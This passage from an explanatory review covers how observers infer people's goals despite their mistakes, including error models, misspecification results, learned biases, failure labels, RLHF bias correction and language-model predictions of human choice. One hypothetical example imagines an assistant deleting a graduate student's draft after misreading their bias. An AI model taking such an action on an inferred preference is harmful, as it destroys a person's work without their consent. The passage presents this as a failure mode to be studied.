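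Making a model's predictions more accurate, the usual way to improve it, doesn't help to identify mistakes. Suppose a driver brakes late at one junction in ten. Two models could both predict this perfectly, even if one represents it as carelessness and the other as a taste for risk. A self-driving car that learned from the first model would brake on time, while one that learned from the second would go on braking late. If the car only had to match the driver, it could copy the late braking without an explanation for it. To drive better than the driver but still as the driver would want, it has to identify which parts of the driver's behaviour to leave out.

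Christiano therefore recommends that researchers working on goal inference focus particularly on how to model people's mistakes and how to find a policy better than the one they are learning from. He thinks simple error models can work in narrow tasks such as driving between two places, where people are nearly rational, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Describing every way people fall short of rationality might be as hard as describing all their behaviour.

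An assistant may not need such a complete description. To stop someone from deleting the wrong folder, it needs to understand a few common mistakes about folders, but it can remain unsure about the person's unrelated preferences. This makes the problem smaller, though the assistant still has to understand those mistakes correctly.

### Four replies to the theorem

People often infer one another's goals correctly, so the inference can't be impossible. The usual replies identify what makes it possible, and most do so by adding an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary.

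A person watching a chess player can imagine wanting to win and missing the mate, but finds it much harder to imagine being the contrary player. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. Since their theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people who agree about one another's goals must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Shared psychology supplies the missing assumption, which is probably a good one for a losing chess move.

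Shared human assumptions are a less reliable guide when people disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about which gambles it was rational to choose, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. A machine built to share human assumptions would therefore have to adopt those of particular people.

An observer who knows none of a planner's goals can't identify the planner by watching it pursue many of them, even if its errors follow the same pattern in every task. The contrary player, with all the goals reversed, explains every task as well as the fallible one does. The reversed buttons showed the same problem on a small scale.

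Knowing a player's goals can rule out some explanations of her behaviour. If a large prize persuades her to try to win ten games, and she plays sensibly in all ten, she cannot be a contrary player, who would have played to lose. Favouring simpler explanations may also help, because a planner that works normally for ten goals and perversely for an eleventh takes longer to describe. The proof that simplicity fails does not cover this case, since it assumes that the observer knows none of the goals. However, the observer must still assume that the prize motivated the player and that she will plan in the same way when nobody has given her a goal.

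Speaking is also behaviour, so the player's complete policy already includes her answer to every possible question, including what she wants. A contrary player who wanted to lose, and wanted the observer to know it, would say that she wanted to win. To learn from her answer, the observer has to assume that people usually know what they want and say so. This assumption is much weaker than perfect rationality and seems true of most conversations about chess. It is less reliable for desires that people hide or have never examined, and even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values.

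**A short list of goals.** Chess researchers usually assume that players want to win, and the maze experiments allowed only three goals, each a different gem. A short list can exclude the perfect optimiser whose only goal is to make exactly the moves observed. But if the list contains both winning and losing, it does not exclude the contrary player. Even with only three gems, an observer who allows any planner at all can explain a walk to the blue gem as a badly confused attempt to reach the red one, so the observer has to restrict the planners as well.

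Another possibility is to look beyond behaviour. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only two particular cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the two cards. She calls in either case, but if she were a computer program, someone reading her code could see whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

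This avoids the theorem, which concerns only what a person does. But it requires knowing that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning. Nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain, so a neuroscientist would need other evidence about what each part represents.

### When a wrong error model does no harm

An observer who has to assume an error model will probably get part of it wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which mistakes in the model still let the observer learn a usable reward function.

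Skalse and Abate suppose that a program with unlimited data learns a reward function using one rule linking rewards to policies, when people actually follow another. They count the result as good enough if the learned reward function is equivalent to the true one, and they use two standards of equivalence. The weaker standard requires both reward functions to have the same best policies. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

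The difference matters when the best policy is unavailable. Suppose a diner values soup at 1, salad at 0.6 and going hungry at 0, and a program learns the values 1, 0.3 and 0. The program is right that soup is best, but if it can offer only salad or a gamble with even odds of soup and nothing, it will choose the gamble, which it values at 0.5, although the diner would prefer the salad.

Skalse and Abate studied the three rules that IRL programs usually assume:

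- *Perfect optimality* is highly sensitive to error. An observer who sees someone take the slower of two routes once in a while must conclude that the person considers them equally good.
- *Boltzmann rationality* tolerates at least moderate errors in the assumed rule.
- *Causal entropy maximisation*, a related rule in which the agent also values variety in its own choices, falls somewhere between the other two.

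For a single choice, assuming Boltzmann rationality can lead to correct conclusions about a person's preferences even when the assumption is not exactly right. If the person really has β = 2 and the observer assumes β = 1, the observer will infer differences in value that are twice their true size, but will still rank every option and every gamble correctly. If the person does not follow the Boltzmann model but still chooses better options more often, the observer may misjudge gambles but will still identify the best option. However, the short-sighted chess player usually takes the rook, so the observer would wrongly conclude that taking it was the better move.

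None of the three rules is robust to an error in the assumed *discount factor*, the number by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay. For instance, a person with a discount factor of 0.5 can have a biscuit worth 1 now or a cake worth 4 after three steps. The cake is worth only 0.5 to them when they choose, so they usually take the biscuit. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9, but is right about everything else, will infer that the cake is worth about 0.69. If both were available immediately, a machine using this estimate would hand over the biscuit, although the person would prefer the cake.

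None of the rules tolerates an error about the dynamics either, which is less surprising given the reversed buttons. The discount factor is more worrying because, as Skalse and Abate note, researchers often choose it fairly arbitrarily. Their analysis shows whether a wrong assumption still leads to the right answer, but not how large the error is when it doesn't. The size of the error depends on the task, and researchers can measure it in simulations.

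### Separating beliefs from preferences

Economists usually take the choice formula as given, which rules out the contrary player. They then ask what choices reveal about a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns to show why the answer is still not unique. In a problem with ten situations and three actions, a policy contains 20 independent numbers, while the rewards, beliefs and discount factor that might explain it contain more than 300.

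What the policy does reveal is differences in total value:

log P(a | s) − log P(a′ | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

Q is again the expected total reward, and the noise has a scale of 1. The observer learns that someone expects more reward from one action than from another, but not whether the first is pleasant in itself or leads to something pleasant later.

A perfect fit to behaviour proves little about what a person wants. If each action's reward is set to the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses it, the rewards reproduce the person's behaviour exactly, whatever the person wants. This is a noisy version of explaining the chess player's moves by saying that she wants to make exactly those moves.

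More generally, adding a bonus for entering a room and an equal penalty for leaving it, adjusted for the delay, does not change the person's choices, so an observer cannot tell whether such a bonus is part of the person's rewards. This does no harm as long as the rooms stay connected in the same way. But the observer will have attached the bonus to opening a particular door, and if that door later leads somewhere else, the estimated rewards may predict the wrong behaviour.

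Further assumptions can remove the ambiguity. In each row of the table, the observer also assumes the choice formula.

| What else the observer assumes | What choices can then reveal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Differences in total value between actions |
| The person's beliefs and discount factor, and the reward for one action in each situation | All the other rewards |
| The person's beliefs and discount factor, with observations from two sufficiently different environments | All the rewards, up to a constant |
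| The rewards, and a restricted form for the beliefs | The beliefs |

Economists often supply the missing beliefs by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate those probabilities from records of what happened. This assumption rules out the student who expected to find a Mexican food truck, so an observer who relied on it would misread his walk.

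The value assigned to the single known reward may also be wrong. Rawat and Rust describe a model of people reading serial fiction, in which Lee and colleagues (2026) set the value of giving up to zero. This is reasonable if readers who stop go and do something else. But if stopping is a relief after a dull chapter, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model still fits the readers' choices perfectly.

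Researchers can recover beliefs when the goal is obvious. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players deciding where to serve. We can reasonably assume that a server values winning the game at 1 and losing it at 0, so their choices can reveal how they think each serve affects their chances. Rawat and Rust also had to limit the forms those beliefs could take.

Some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the data, so they can be made without resolving the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite work that identifies such predictions, which can be enough for an economist studying a particular policy change.

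### Demonstrators who are all imperfect

Many inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that the expert they learn from is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes several imperfect demonstrators and a limit on how much reward each one loses compared with the best possible behaviour. It does not assume any particular pattern of mistakes. The method keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

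Suppose there are three routes to work, A, B and C, whose values add up to 1. One driver always takes A, which is at most 0.1 worse than the best route. From this alone, C could be worth as much as 0.55. A second driver always takes B, which is at most 0.3 worse than the best route. With both limits, C can be worth no more than about 0.47. The second driver's choices are a worse guide to the best route, but they still narrow the range of values C could have.

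Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of possible reward functions, and give a condition under which it must shrink. Their other main results concern how closely this set matches the set of reward functions under which the true best policy is optimal. They measure the mismatch by the furthest this policy could fall short of optimal under any reward function still in the first set.

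One theorem bounds the mismatch when some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best behaviour and their permitted losses are small. Another requires that, for every seriously wrong reward function, some demonstrator's loss limit rules it out, but no demonstrator has to be nearly optimal. Kim and colleagues show that finitely many demonstrators can be enough. They also construct cases in which their own method can make the mismatch arbitrarily small, while two standard methods, one based on Boltzmann-like choice and one on ranking the demonstrators, keep a substantial error.

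These guarantees hold only if the declared limits are true. If the routes are really worth 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5, the second driver loses 0.45, which exceeds the declared limit of 0.3, and the method will discard the true values. A generous limit avoids this but rules out fewer possible values. Someone also has to set the limits without knowing the true rewards, which requires a judgement about rationality of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour cannot provide.

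The method also never rules out a reward function that values everything equally, because every choice is equally good under it. This is the same reward function as the creature of habit's. Kim and colleagues add rules for choosing a more informative reward function from those that remain.

### People who are still learning

People may also make fewer mistakes with practice, which gives an observer another kind of evidence. Someone who tries several kinds of film and settles on thrillers probably likes thrillers best, even if their early choices were poor. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what an observer can infer from such a learner. The learner finds out how rewarding each action was, but the observer sees only the actions.

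Their weaker assumption is that the learner has *no regret*, meaning that the average reward it loses per step, compared with always acting as well as possible, shrinks towards zero. This excludes the contrary player, who would keep losing reward indefinitely. The observer can then do nearly as well as the learner by predicting that the best action in each situation is whatever the learner last did there. In a problem with a single situation and rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on these predictions exceeds the upper bound on the learner's own total loss by at most 1.

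The observer cannot generally learn the rest of the reward function. If someone watches only thrillers from the first evening, they may dislike every other kind of film or enjoy all kinds equally. Either way, they would have no regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that, whatever method the observer uses, the average error never shrinks to zero in some cases.

The stronger assumption is that the learner makes Boltzmann choices based on reward estimates that approach the true values, and that the observer knows β. The rewards must also add up to a fixed total, because adding the same amount to every reward would not change the choices. The observer can then recover the whole reward function by counting how often the learner takes each action. Once the learner has tried every action, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero with high probability. For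 example, if β = 1 and a viewer settles at 70% thrillers, 20% comedies and 10% documentaries, then thrillers are worth about 1.25 more to the viewer than comedies, and comedies about 0.69 more than documentaries.

On this assumption, a person who sometimes chooses badly reveals more than one who never does, because an observer can infer how bad each mistake is from how often the person makes it. But this works only if worse mistakes really are rarer, and both assumptions require the learner to improve. A chess player who repeats the same faulty opening for years satisfies neither assumption, and an observer using either method would conclude that the player prefers the positions the opening leads to.

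## Simulations in which the assumed kind of error is wrong

To find out how much harm a wrong error model does, researchers simulate a person with a known reward function and bias. A program infers the reward function from the person's actions, using an error model that may not match the bias, and the researchers compare the result with the true reward function.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains why real people are hard to use for this. Experimenters cannot choose a person's biases, and they can find out what the person wants only from their behaviour or answers. To interpret those, experimenters would have to make assumptions about the biases they want to study.

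The observer's score is its *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the observer gives to the true reward function. An observer who is certain and right scores 0. One who thinks four reward functions, including the true one, are equally likely scores 1.39, and one who gives the true reward function a probability of 1% scores 4.6.

### What a short-sighted person reveals

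Chan and colleagues start from the standard equation for planning, in which the value V of a situation s is

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

A rational person takes the action a with the highest expected reward, including the value of the next situation s′ discounted by γ. Each simulated bias changes one part of the equation. Softening the maximum models someone who chooses with Boltzmann noise. Distorting the probabilities P models an optimist, or someone who overestimates their control over chance events. Distorting the rewards R models someone who feels losses more strongly than gains. Lowering γ, or stopping the calculation after a few steps, models someone short-sighted.

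An observer can learn more about what a person wants if that person plans only a few steps ahead. Suppose a hungry person passes a kiosk on the way to a restaurant. The observer knows the restaurant is worth 4 to that person and thinks the kiosk is equally likely to be worth 0, 1, 2 or 3. Someone who plans the whole walk will go to the restaurant in every case, so the observer learns nothing about the kiosk. Someone who looks only a few steps ahead will stop at the kiosk if it is worth anything, so the observer learns whether its value is above 0.

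| What the observer sees and assumes | Kiosk worth 0 | Worth 1 | Worth 2 | Worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| A far-sighted person goes to the restaurant; the observer knows they are far-sighted | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| A short-sighted person stops at the kiosk; the observer knows they are short-sighted | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The same stop; the observer assumes Boltzmann noise, β = 1 | 4% | 10% | 26% | 59% |

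The kiosk's value matters mainly when the restaurant is closed, because otherwise an assistant can take the person to the restaurant.

In a driving simulation by Chan and colleagues, a driver wanted to move, without losing speed, into a lane with two slower cars. The researchers gave the driver one of four reward functions, which differed in how much speed mattered, and had the driver plan 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. The observer knew how far ahead the driver planned.

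| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability of the true reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars however much speed mattered, so the observer had to guess among four reward functions. With a shorter horizon, a driver who cared enough about speed overtook by going off the road. The advantage of the shorter horizon here is that the observer learns something from whether the driver overtook or merged. The scores are close to what that information alone would produce. An observer would score 0.693 if two of the four reward functions led to overtaking and two to merging, and 0.824 if the split was three to one, as it is with the kiosk.

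The researchers also generated 20 small random worlds with 64 possible reward functions. For every bias except the distorted view of gains and losses, an observer who knew the bias learned more after 30 steps from a biased person than from a rational one, at one or more strengths of the bias. The observer learned less at many other strengths. Bias can therefore make behaviour more informative, but these simulations don't show that people's biases are usually at the helpful strengths.

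### Mistaking short sight for noise

An observer who attributes the stop at the kiosk to random noise will infer that the kiosk is nearly as good as the restaurant, because noise is more likely to cause small sacrifices than large ones. If the kiosk is really worth 1, watching lowers the probability this observer gives to the right answer from 25% to 10%.

Chan and colleagues also found in their simulations that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could leave the observer worse off than relying on the prior. The damage from assuming the wrong bias was much greater than the differences between correctly modelled biases.

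An observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. An observer who confused two forms of short-sightedness, a steep discount and a fixed horizon, also did better than one who ignored short-sightedness altogether. A rough error model may therefore be enough to avoid the worst mistakes, although extracting the extra information in biased behaviour still requires a precise one.

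Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, cite an earlier warning by Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans about assuming the wrong kind of error. In one of their examples, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. A rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, because waiting only makes finishing slightly less rewarding. After six days, a program that allows only for noise assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. When she finally does it, the program infers that her behavior was very noisy throughout, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it started. A program that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

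Replacing noise with a specific bias helps only if the bias is roughly right. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A program that attributed every mistake to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and a helpful assistant might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

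### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

Shah and colleagues tried to have a program learn people's biases from data. Behaviour alone cannot separate biases from goals, so they added assumptions. The program assumes throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. Beyond that, they tried two options:

- *Some goals are known.* The program first watches 7,000 tasks with known rewards and trains a neural network to plan as the person does. It then holds this learned planner fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour in 1,000 other tasks.
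- *The person is close to optimal.* The program trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour in 8,000 tasks, none with known rewards.

The tasks were mazes in which seven squares gave positive or negative rewards. The twelve simulated people were an optimal planner and five biased ones, each with and without Boltzmann noise. To score an inferred reward function, the researchers planned optimally for it and measured how much true reward the plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network to imitate either an optimal or a Boltzmann agent and used it to infer rewards.

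| Simulated person | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn from known goals | Learn, starting from optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Short-sighted | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Noise only | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Gives in to temptation, with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

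Learning the bias did best on average, mainly because it avoided very low scores. For people without noise, assuming optimality worked about as well, probably because a program can score well without inferring every square's value correctly. If a biased person still reaches the best square in the end, the program can infer where it is and earn most of the reward by going there, even if it is wrong about the other six squares. Log loss would penalise those errors.

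The neural network was also a mediocre planner. Replacing it with an exact calculation raised the score for the optimal person from 86–89% to 98.1%. The same calculation, which ignored bias, scored at least 96% for four of the five biased people whose actions had no noise, and 87.5% for the fifth, who was short-sighted. In these mazes, planning accurately with a slightly wrong error model worked better than learning the right bias with an inaccurate planner. But the exact calculation scored only 8.7% for the person whose only flaw was noise. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for now, programs need a compromise between learning biases from data and building in known ones.

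They also left out the initial training on an optimal agent. The score fell to 2.6% of the maximum, yet the resulting program predicted the optimal person's moves in new mazes better, at 72% compared with 64%. Choosing between the programs by their predictions would therefore have favored the one that had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted. This illustrates Christiano's point that better predictions do not identify mistakes.

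### Small errors in the error model

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that even a nearly correct error model can lead an observer to infer a badly wrong reward function. When actions can vary continuously, for any data and any assumed error model, there is a possible person whose behaviour matches the model arbitrarily closely but whose reward function differs from the inferred one by a squared error more than half the largest possible.

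In one of their examples, a person sets a dial anywhere from 0 to 1. The observer sees one setting, at 1, and infers that the person likes high settings. The person actually likes low settings, but is also oddly drawn to a tiny interval around the observed one, where each exact value is a billion times more likely than that preference would make it. If the interval is a trillionth of the dial wide, the person lands in it about once in a thousand tries. The observer's model is therefore accurate for almost all of the person's choices, but wrong about the one the observer saw.

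Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the bias has to fall exactly on the observed actions. They show that the error is bounded if the probabilities of actions change smoothly enough with the reward:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

Divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The number c measures how sharply the logarithm of each action's probability curves as the reward changes, and it must be above zero for both the person and the model. Roughly, this means that an action that becomes less likely as a reward rises must not become more likely again as the reward rises further. For example, someone who comes to prefer chocolate to vanilla should not switch back when chocolate gets even better. Hong and colleagues found a three-by-three maze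 that violates this condition. Moving up is the best choice when a certain reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

The bound can also be very loose. For a Boltzmann choice with β = 1 between two options, 2/c is 44 if their values may differ by up to 3, and about 44,000 if they may differ by up to 10. A person who almost always picks the better option reveals little about how much better it is, so a small error in the model can greatly change the estimate.

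Further results limit the divergence that a false belief or a wrong discount factor can cause. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that no standard method tolerates a wrong discount factor, because they asked whether the inferred reward function would be equivalent to the true one, whereas Hong and colleagues ask how far from it the inferred one could be. In Hong and colleagues' mazes, however, the limit for false beliefs is about 75,000 times the error in the believed probabilities. That guarantees little unless c is very large, so their experiments are more informative than the limit.

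In those experiments, the simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, cared too little about the future, misjudged the power of a spacecraft's engines or were still learning to fly it. The program inferred one number, such as the position of the landing pad. In each case, its estimate was close when the person differed only slightly from the model.

Another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples suggests that large errors can arise even when the person isn't unusual. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A program that infers that they enjoy boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A program that infers the real goal could predict all 100 days, but one small error in its model of how the person plans might remove that advantage. The longer the plan, the less the predictions depend on getting the goal right.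 The experiments with a single unknown number could not reveal this problem, because the program never had to choose between such different explanations.

### How lifelike the simulated biases are

Most of these biases come from psychology, but researchers had to simplify them to fit a maze. Shah and colleagues mention that people think events are more likely when they can easily recall examples. They saw no obvious way to reproduce this in their tasks, so they used agents that were uniformly overconfident or underconfident about where a step would take them.

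Each simulated person also has one or two biases of constant strength. Real people have a mixture of biases, some not yet described, whose strength varies with the circumstances. Professional chess players' errors, for example, varied with the clock, the score and the length of the game. Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, which would undermine their assumption that a person always plans in the same way.

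Hong and colleagues made the closest comparison with real behaviour. They recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, which fits what Reddy and colleagues saw in the same game. Hong and colleagues then used the program in place of a real person and gave the observer a series of error models, starting with a nearly optimal pilot and mixing in more and more of the program's behaviour. As the share of that behaviour grew, the observer inferred the landing pad's position steadily more accurately.

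The bias in this test was real, and nobody had to name it. But each model improved by including more of the right answer, which researchers trying to understand people cannot do. They might add a bias that improves most predictions but makes the important ones worse. The ten players were also combined into a single imitation, so the test cannot show how they differed.

### Demonstrations labelled as failures

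The adults in Meltzoff's experiments gave no sign that they had failed, but people teaching a robot can tell it when they fail. Labeling an attempt as a failure rules out the worst misreading, that the person wanted what happened, without requiring a theory of why the person failed.

Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Donut as I do*, developed two methods that learn from failed attempts by deliberately not repeating them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *How Robots Can Learn From Your Pathetic Failures*, a person tried and failed to prop up a block and to toss a ball into a basket, and the robot then tried variations until it succeeded. The "donut" is the range of attempts around the failed one, which is the hole. The methods therefore use an error model in which people who fail usually come close. But the robot has to recognise success, so it learns how to reach the goal rather than what the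 goal is.

*Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems* applied the idea to table tennis. The robot learned faster from people's failed attempts than from random shots, so the failed attempts evidently contained useful information about how to make a good shot. The robot also became more reliable than any of the people who taught it.

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, use failures to infer the reward function. They point out that people learning by trial and error produce failures anyway, and that in some tasks failing on purpose is easier than succeeding. As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains, their program looks for behaviour whose measured features resemble those of the successes and differ from those of the failures. Suppose a robot sees people carry a tray past a table. They always walk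 at 1 metre per second, but they stay 50 centimetres from the table in the successes and only 10 centimetres away in the failures. The robot could not tell from the successes alone whether the distance matters. Comparing them with the failures suggests that it does, and that speed did not cause the failures.

Both approaches need substantial human help. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) notes that Grollman and Billard's method needs someone to sort the failures into overshoots and undershoots. Shiarlis and colleagues' method needs labelled successes as well as failures, and a reward function that is a weighted sum of known features, so the program could not have learned that distance from the table mattered if nobody had thought to measure it.

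Failure labels also help when a machine learns by itself. Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, reward a program for behaving unlike recorded failures, which gives it some guidance long before its first success. But most records of everyday behaviour have no labels, and someone who adds them must already know what the person was trying to do.

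### Errors of attention

A driver may know that ice is slippery and plan well, yet skid because they never noticed the ice. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model such a driver as planning perfectly in a simplified picture of the road that contains only some of the objects. A picture is more likely if it leads to better driving, if it contains fewer objects and if it suits the driver's habits of attention:

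P(picture) ∝ exp(value of the resulting driving − number of objects + bias)

A driver from southern California might have a negative bias for ice. The program is given the reward function and looks for the biases that make the driver's route most probable. Standard IRL, which assumes that drivers see everything, might instead infer that someone who drives straight over the ice doesn't mind skidding.

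In simulations with 1,000 drivers, the program recovered a bias about traffic cones, which do little damage, more accurately than one about parked cars, which end the trip. Under the formula, if noticing a cone improves the drive by 4, a driver with no bias notices it 95% of the time and a driver with a bias of −10 notices it about 0.1% of the time. If noticing a parked car improves the drive by 50, both drivers practically always notice it, so their behaviour towards it is practically the same. The program therefore learns least about the biases that would be most dangerous if they were strong enough to affect behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues also used road scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, but the drivers whose attention they inferred there were simulated too.

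A robot can sometimes settle whether someone was inattentive or indifferent by raising the matter with them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup. In the researchers' model, the probability of a path τ is

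P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ measures a feature such as the distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. If either θᵢ or βᵢ is zero, the feature has no effect on the path, so watching cannot distinguish the two explanations.

The robot looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person had been controlling them. A language model helps it ignore features that nobody is likely to care about. The robot then says, for instance, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. Merker and colleagues report that this method recovered people's preferences better than random questions or further watching, both in simulation and in a study with a real robot arm.

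The method will miss errors that people make consistently. Someone who finds it awkward to reach around the laptop may pass too close to it every time. The distance would hardly vary, so the robot would treat it as a preference and not ask about it.

### Biased judgements in human feedback

Systems that learn from people's choices between two answers usually also assume Boltzmann noise, with the same β for every choice. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) instead vary β in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. They cite the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active philosophy graduate and judge which of two descriptions of her is more probable. Most say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

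A language model estimates the probability D that a given choice reflects a bias of this sort, and the training program then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

Here t is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how abruptly it falls. The estimate takes into account the answer the person chose as well as the question, so someone who gets the Linda problem right keeps their full influence.

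To simulate biased feedback, the researchers took questions with known answers and marked the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. When two answers start with equal scores, training on a choice between them pushes the scores apart in proportion to β. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, a judge that gives biased choices a D of 0.8 and sound ones 0.2 assigns them β values of about 0.05 and 0.95, so three biased choices count for less than one sound one. If the judge separates them less clearly, with D values of 0.55 and 0.45, the β values are 0.38 and 0.62, and three biased choices outweigh one sound one.

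Horter and colleagues report that models trained in this way chose the unbiased answer significantly more often than models trained without the adjustment, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. For the larger of their two datasets, they needed 20 examples of each bias with known answers, because the judge systematically got some kinds of bias the wrong way round. This correction is possible for probability puzzles but harder for questions of taste or values, where researchers may disagree about which choice is biased. Lowering β also treats a biased choice as unreliable. This can stop the choice from doing harm, but it cannot use the direction of the bias to work out what the person would have preferred without it.

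*Learning from Failures* (2025) takes almost the opposite approach to difficult comparisons. It trains harder on "failures", the pairs of answers that the learned reward function ranks wrongly or can barely separate, instead of treating them as noise. This makes sense if the person was right and the reward function is missing something, but if the person was biased, the extra training would teach the system that bias.

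## Tests of language models and household assistants

Most of the observers described so far relied on someone to specify what a person might want and how the person might go wrong. A language model may not need this, because it learns to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing. People often write about locking their keys in the car or putting salt in their coffee, and they usually mention what they had meant to do. A model trained on enough of these accounts might be able to infer a goal from a mistake.

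The drawback of a language model is that researchers have to test it to find out what it assumes about human error, whereas they know what a Boltzmann observer assumes because they chose its formula.

### One weak move in two games

Armstrong, who had proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal goals, tried an early test of this kind on the language model GPT-3. Russell had questioned whether the proof mattered in practice. He argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose that Garry Kasparov, who won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, had been trying to lose and won by mistake. Armstrong agreed, but added that he had sometimes tried to lose to his own young daughter and won by mistake, because she missed the chance he had left her.

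Armstrong gave GPT-3 two descriptions of Kasparov moving his queen to one square when another would have been better. In one, Kasparov was playing Deep Blue for $700,000. In the other, he was playing his young daughter and trying to encourage her. Armstrong asked each time whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered with a definite yes for the Deep Blue match. For the game with his daughter, it answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying chess.

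Armstrong concluded that language models absorb people's normative assumptions from text and can supply what behaviour leaves out. His two prompts support a narrower claim, that GPT-3 had a sensible Bayesian prior for each setting. The move was the same in both, so only the context can explain the different answers. The prompts did not test how the move itself affected those answers, which might have been the same if Kasparov had played brilliantly. The second prompt also nearly gave away the answer by mentioning encouragement. A test of the error model would keep the setting the same and change the mistake, for example by comparing a slightly weak queen move with one that loses the queen.

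### Gambles and sweets

Larger tests suggest that language models expect too few mistakes. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how people choose between gambles. For example, someone might choose between a certain $50 and a 50% chance of $110. The gamble pays $55 on average, but many people would take the $50. The researchers used 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people.

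The table shows how well the models' predictions correlated with people's choices and with the rule of always picking the higher average payoff. The models reasoned step by step before answering.

| Who chose or predicted | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the higher average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| People | not applicable | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
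| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |

Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.60, and it seemed to ignore the probabilities in some problems. Reasoning raised the correlation slightly but increased the average squared error, probably because the model then gave one confident answer to questions on which people were divided. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead of people's, its predictions became less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

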